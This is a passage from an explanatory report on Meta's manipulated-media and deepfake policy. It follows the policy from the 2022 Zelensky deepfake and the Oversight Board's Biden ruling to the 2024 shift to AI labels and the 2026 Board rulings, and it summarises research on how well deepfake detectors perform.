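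One well-documented removal involved a deepfake of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky. It appeared on a reportedly compromised website on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and began to spread. The video seemed to show him accepting some of Russia's demands, according to Fox Business' *Meta 'identified and removed' deepfake video of Zelenskyy bowing to Russian demands*. Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of security policy, said the company had removed it for violating its "policy against misleading manipulated media", the 2020 rule.

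Gleicher did not say how Meta found the video, but Meta had little need for a detector. A Ukrainian television station had reportedly aired the video after a hack, and Engadget's *Facebook removed a deepfake video of Zelensky* (2022) noted that the fact-checking site Snopes called it "poorly done". The video may therefore not have met the condition that an average person would not notice the edit. Meta seems to have applied the condition loosely, which is understandable in a war.

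### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors' scores on standard benchmarks have kept rising, but as *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) points out, their performance on real-world fakes has not kept pace. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that circulated during 2024 and found that their AUC for video was 50 per cent lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90 per cent accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and they remained less accurate than human forensic analysts.

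*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the test most relevant to the 2020 rule, using 173 political videos collected from social media. The best academic detector had an AUC of 0.737. This is almost exactly what the best contest entries achieved on internet videos five years earlier, though the two sets of videos are too different for a strict comparison.

Three commercial video detectors classified between 45 and 77 per cent of the videos correctly. Most of the videos were fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would have been right 81.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had a much better AUC of 0.853 but classified only 69 per cent of the videos correctly. It was fairly good at ranking the videos by how suspicious they were, but much worse at choosing the cutoff for calling a video fake. Newer models may do better.

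Fully generated scenes are also difficult to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on AI-generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Seven specialised detectors, which had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier tests, averaged between 0.44 and 0.57, roughly the same as guessing. Multimodal AI models trained further for detection caught 46 per cent of the fakes on average, but only 1.4 per cent after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media. The clips did not show named people saying things they had never said, so the results may not carry over to the videos that the 2020 rule banned.

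A 2025 successor to Facebook's contest had more encouraging results. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which entrants never saw the test videos, which came from 13 AI generators and 21 genuine sources. The winner caught 84 per cent of the fakes and correctly passed 88 per cent of the genuine videos. One team trained on the output of only one generator and still did well across the generators, so detectors may have become better at handling unfamiliar fakes.

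Ordinary processing, such as recompressing, resizing or blurring the videos, cut the winner's average accuracy on fake and genuine videos from 86 to 74 per cent. Even without such changes, it wrongly flagged 12 per cent of genuine videos, which would mean about 120,000 false alarms in a million uploads. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no detector in the competition could work at a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, the rate that produced 9,999 false flags in the invented example.

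## The altered Biden video and the change from removal to labels

In October 2022 President Joe Biden voted in the midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. Biden placed one above her chest, as she had told him to, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of the exchange. Someone had edited it without AI, looping the moment when his hand touched her so that he seemed to be groping her. The caption called him a "sick pedophile".

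The post had about 30 views and no shares, though other posts with the same clip had gone viral that January. A user reported it as hate speech, and Meta closed the report automatically. On appeal a human reviewer left the post up, and the user took the case to the Oversight Board.

On 5 February 2024 the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the clip up. The 2020 rule did not cover the clip, because it was edited without AI and did not make Biden appear to say words he hadn't said. The majority also thought that anyone could see that the clip had been looped. But the Board called the rule "incoherent" and urged Meta to revise it quickly, because 2024 had a record number of elections.

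### The Board's objections to the rule

The Board judges Meta's rules by international human rights standards, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. The Board found fault with the 2020 rule on all three points, beginning with the differences between its two published versions.

Meta's stated aim was to stop manipulated media from misleading people. The Oversight Board said this alone did not justify restricting speech, especially in politics, where people disagree about which claims are misleading. It would have accepted protecting the right to vote as an aim, but Meta had not tied the rule to that aim or to any specific harm. Board co-chair Michael McConnell said in a Board statement that political speech sometimes includes claims that are false "but not demonstrably harmful".

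One version of the rule gave a further reason, which was that, according to experts, discussion often cannot correct false beliefs about manipulated media. The Board noted that Meta gave no evidence for this. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Monika Bickert's defence of labels in 2020, because if discussion can't correct such beliefs, a fact-check label on a slowed video would not do much good either.

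The Board saw no good reason for the policy to cover only video, only AI-made content and only fabricated speech. Fake audio can be more misleading than fake video because it gives the audience fewer clues. The Board agreed with the policy's 2020 critics that cheap fakes can mislead people just as effectively as deepfakes. It added that nobody could reliably separate AI-made content from other content at Facebook's scale.

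Meta said the policy covered only words because fake speech had seemed misleading and detectable in 2020. The Board doubted that this reasoning still held, since the tools for faking actions had improved and more people could use them.

The Board argued that Meta could usually prevent the harm with a label, which restricts speech less than removal. Viewers who see a label know that someone has altered the video and can judge its message for themselves, while deleting the video can "fuel accusations of coverup and bias". A mistaken label also does less damage than a mistaken deletion. The Board did not think Meta needed to cover the video with a warning screen.

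The Board wanted Meta to apply these labels without waiting for fact-checkers. In the Biden case, fact-checkers had rated many posts containing the clip, but they rated each video together with its caption. Meta's software therefore labelled only posts that matched both, and the post the Board reviewed had a different caption, so it got no label. The Board asked Meta to label the video itself wherever it appeared.

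The Board knew that labels have weaknesses. It left photographs out of its proposal, partly because Meta might be able to label only a small share of the altered ones, and people might then trust the rest. It also cited evidence from Meta that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many of them. Both concerns also apply to video and audio, but the Board did not treat them as reasons to keep the removal policy.

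Some members wanted Meta to remove the Biden post even under the existing rules. They argued that a false video that people might take as evidence of a serious crime is not protected speech, that the video was defamatory and damaged elections, and that only removal would prevent the harm. This argument is hard to apply to a post that about 30 people saw, but it is stronger for the copies that had gone viral, because a viewer who notices the loop may still believe that the touching happened.

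### What Meta changed in 2024

The Board made three recommendations:

- Extend the rule to audio, to invented actions and to media altered by any method.
- Define, in a single policy, the harms that the rule is meant to prevent, beyond people being misled.
- Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and label it instead.

The first recommendation alone would have required Facebook to delete far more posts, probably including the slowed Pelosi video. The first and third together meant Meta would act against many more posts but delete none of them merely for being manipulated.

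Meta accepted all three of the Oversight Board's recommendations on 5 April 2024, the last day of its 60-day deadline. It said it would start labelling AI-made content in May and, in July, stop removing videos solely under the 2020 rule. It wanted to give people time to learn how to disclose their use of AI before the removals ended.

Meta had begun reviewing the rule in spring 2023 and had consulted more than 120 experts, organisations and others in 34 countries. Most of them agreed that Meta should remove only the highest-risk content, where it could show a link to harm. Meta also surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82 per cent favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say. The 2020 rule had removed such invented speech, and the reported figure doesn't compare labels with removal. It is therefore good evidence that people wanted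 labels, but poor evidence that they preferred them to removal.

The new system had two labels. Meta would put the ordinary one, "Made with AI", on video, audio and images if it detected the technical markers that some AI tools leave in their files, or if the person posting disclosed the use of AI. It renamed this label "AI info" in July 2024, after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. The second, high-risk label was for digitally created or altered media with a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter.

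| Media that breaks no other rule | Under the 2020 rule | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing AI video with invented words | Removed | Stays up, with an AI info label if Meta finds markers or the poster discloses AI |
| Convincing AI video of an invented deed | Stays up | Stays up, with an AI info label on the same conditions |
| Fake audio recording made with AI | Stays up | Stays up, with an AI info label on the same conditions |
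| Cheap fake | Stays up | Stays up, with no AI info label |

Meta may add the high-risk label to any of these.

Meta marked all three recommendations as "implementing in full", which overstated what it did. Its ordinary label still depended on whether someone had used AI, a distinction the Board had told it to drop, so the looped Biden clip could not have received that label. The high-risk label covered cheap fakes, but Meta said only that it "may" use it. The Board had also asked for a definition of harm that went beyond misleading people, but Meta offered a threshold for how seriously the public might be deceived.

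The Oversight Board did not press any of these points at the time. In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, it welcomed the announcement and promised to monitor the results.

The Board had said it would count the third recommendation as implemented only once Meta launched the labels and reported how many it had applied in the first 90 days. In its response, Meta gave no numbers but promised an update in its next report on the Board. In September 2026 the Board was still asking for more data on when Meta applies AI labels.

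### The end of fact-checking in the United States

In April 2024 Meta had also said that its network of nearly 100 independent fact-checking organisations would continue to review AI content. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States, and it did so that April. Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and Meta publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note does not reduce a post's reach.

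The programme continued elsewhere, but Meta (2026) said in a report on its practices in Europe that it was still reviewing them in line with the January 2025 announcement.

This mattered most for cheap fakes. Facebook had pointed to fact-checking when people complained that the 2020 rule didn't cover the Pelosi video. A similar video posted in the United States today would get neither an AI info label nor a fact-check label. Viewers would see a warning only if other users agreed on a note or Meta judged the video high-risk.

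Even where fact-checkers still worked, they could not always keep up. In November 2025 the Board ruled on a manipulated video of a protest connected with Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*, about 100,000 people had viewed it. Meta's software flagged the video and queued it for fact-checkers, who never reached it because there were too many other posts. The Board let the video stay up but said it should have had a high-risk label.

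### The Scottish councillor deepfake

The same month, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The video was in an album with a real photograph of her and other named women at a protest against the far right. According to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the album's caption accused her of tax evasion without evidence.

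The album and video had more than 5,000 views. The councillor and one other person reported the video, and both appealed when Meta left it up. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), no human at Meta looked at the video after the reports or the appeals. The other person then appealed to the Board.

More user reports might not have helped. In a later case, 209 users reported an AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, the Hungarian opposition leader, in November 2025, before he won the April 2026 election. Meta sent one of those reports for review and left the video up based on an automated decision, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

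When the Board raised the councillor's case, Meta decided that the video broke no rule and did not warrant an AI label. It told the Board that the video was not high-risk because no election or crisis was imminent, few people had engaged with it, and it was satire that inverted the councillor's real views. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026), a blog post summarising the full ruling, reports these reasons and adds that Meta did not penalise the user for failing to disclose the use of AI.

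These are all reasons for refusing the high-risk label, but they do not explain why the video had no AI info label, which was not supposed to require any special danger. Meta itself said the video appeared to be AI-generated. Most likely, the file had no markers Meta could detect and the user had not disclosed the use of AI. If so, the AI info label depends on users disclosing their use of AI or leaving the markers in place, and people who intend to deceive are the least likely to do either.

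EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checkers, made a related complaint about the Magyar video. It argued that Meta's threshold was too high and that Meta should add an informative label wherever there was a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

### How the Board ruled

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the councillor video for breaking the rule on hateful conduct, not for being fake. The majority found that it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, whereas Meta had read the sentence as a claim about only some refugees. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views rather than at refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection.

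This reasoning gave the councillor little protection. The Board found that the video did not break Meta's rules on bullying and harassment, which protect public figures less than private individuals. If the video had falsely shown her saying something equally damaging to her career but harmless to refugees, the majority would have left it up with a label.

The Board split again on what Meta should have done if the video had not been hateful. The majority wanted a high-risk label and, Bot Mutiny reports, called Meta's arguments about timing and reach "unconvincing". One minority preferred the AI info label. Another favoured removal, because the harm was grave and because Meta applies few AI labels in practice. The second minority was more persuasive about Meta's record, since a label that Meta never applies can't be the less restrictive alternative to removal.

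This was the third time in a year that the Board had said a video should have had a high-risk label, after the Duterte protest video and an AI-generated video from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. In the war case, decided in March 2026, Meta investigated the accounts behind the video only after the Board asked about them, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. The Board recommended a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), it also asked Meta to invest in better detection tools and to show users where media came from.

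### Whether the 2020 rule would have removed the video

The councillor video had invented words and was almost certainly made with AI, so it clearly met two of the old rule's main conditions. It is less clear whether it met another, that an average person would not notice the fakery. The sound does not quite match the movements of her face, and Meta's reviewers used to treat that as a sign that viewers could tell a video was fake. But the Board called the portrayal realistic and noticed the mismatch only "on closer inspection", and few people look that closely at a short video on Facebook. The video probably met this condition too.

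The satire exception might still have protected the councillor video. Meta called the video satire in 2026, and some Board members agreed. Facebook had accepted the same defence for a video of Mark Zuckerberg, but that video was made by named artists and was about the man who ran the company. The councillor video appeared beside a real photograph of her and an accusation of tax evasion, which makes any joke much harder to recognise.

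Even if the video had clearly broken the 2020 rule, someone at Meta would have had to watch it before Facebook could remove it. The Board suspected that only specialist teams could apply the rule. If so, a video with two reports and a few thousand views might never have reached them. The rule would probably have banned the video, but Facebook could easily have left it up.

### The recommendations of September 2026

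The Board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". It made nine recommendations in the councillor's case, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*. They include using the high-risk label more widely, showing content with that label to fewer people and punishing accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content. The Board also wanted a warning screen over some AI-generated content. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board asked Meta to prioritise user reports of AI content, which might have led to a human reviewing the councillor's complaint.

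In 2024 the Board had said that labels could work without warning screens, and had worried that reducing a post's reach harmed free expression. By 2026 it wanted both warning screens and reduced reach for the riskiest AI content. It had not gone back to removal, but it no longer thought a small notice under a video was enough.

A second ruling that day concerned an AI-made video mocking a young Muslim woman who campaigned for better education about menstrual health. It showed her exercising absurdly and eating junk food. Meta had a rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" of private individuals, but Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the rule did not cover invented actions. Meta had agreed more than two years earlier that faked actions matter as much as faked speech, but it had not closed that gap. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as bullying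 and asked it to extend the rule to deepfakes of private individuals saying or doing things they had not.

Meta said it would comply with the order in the campaigner's case within seven days. It had 60 days to answer the recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*), which gave it until 16 November 2026. By early December it did not appear to have published an answer.
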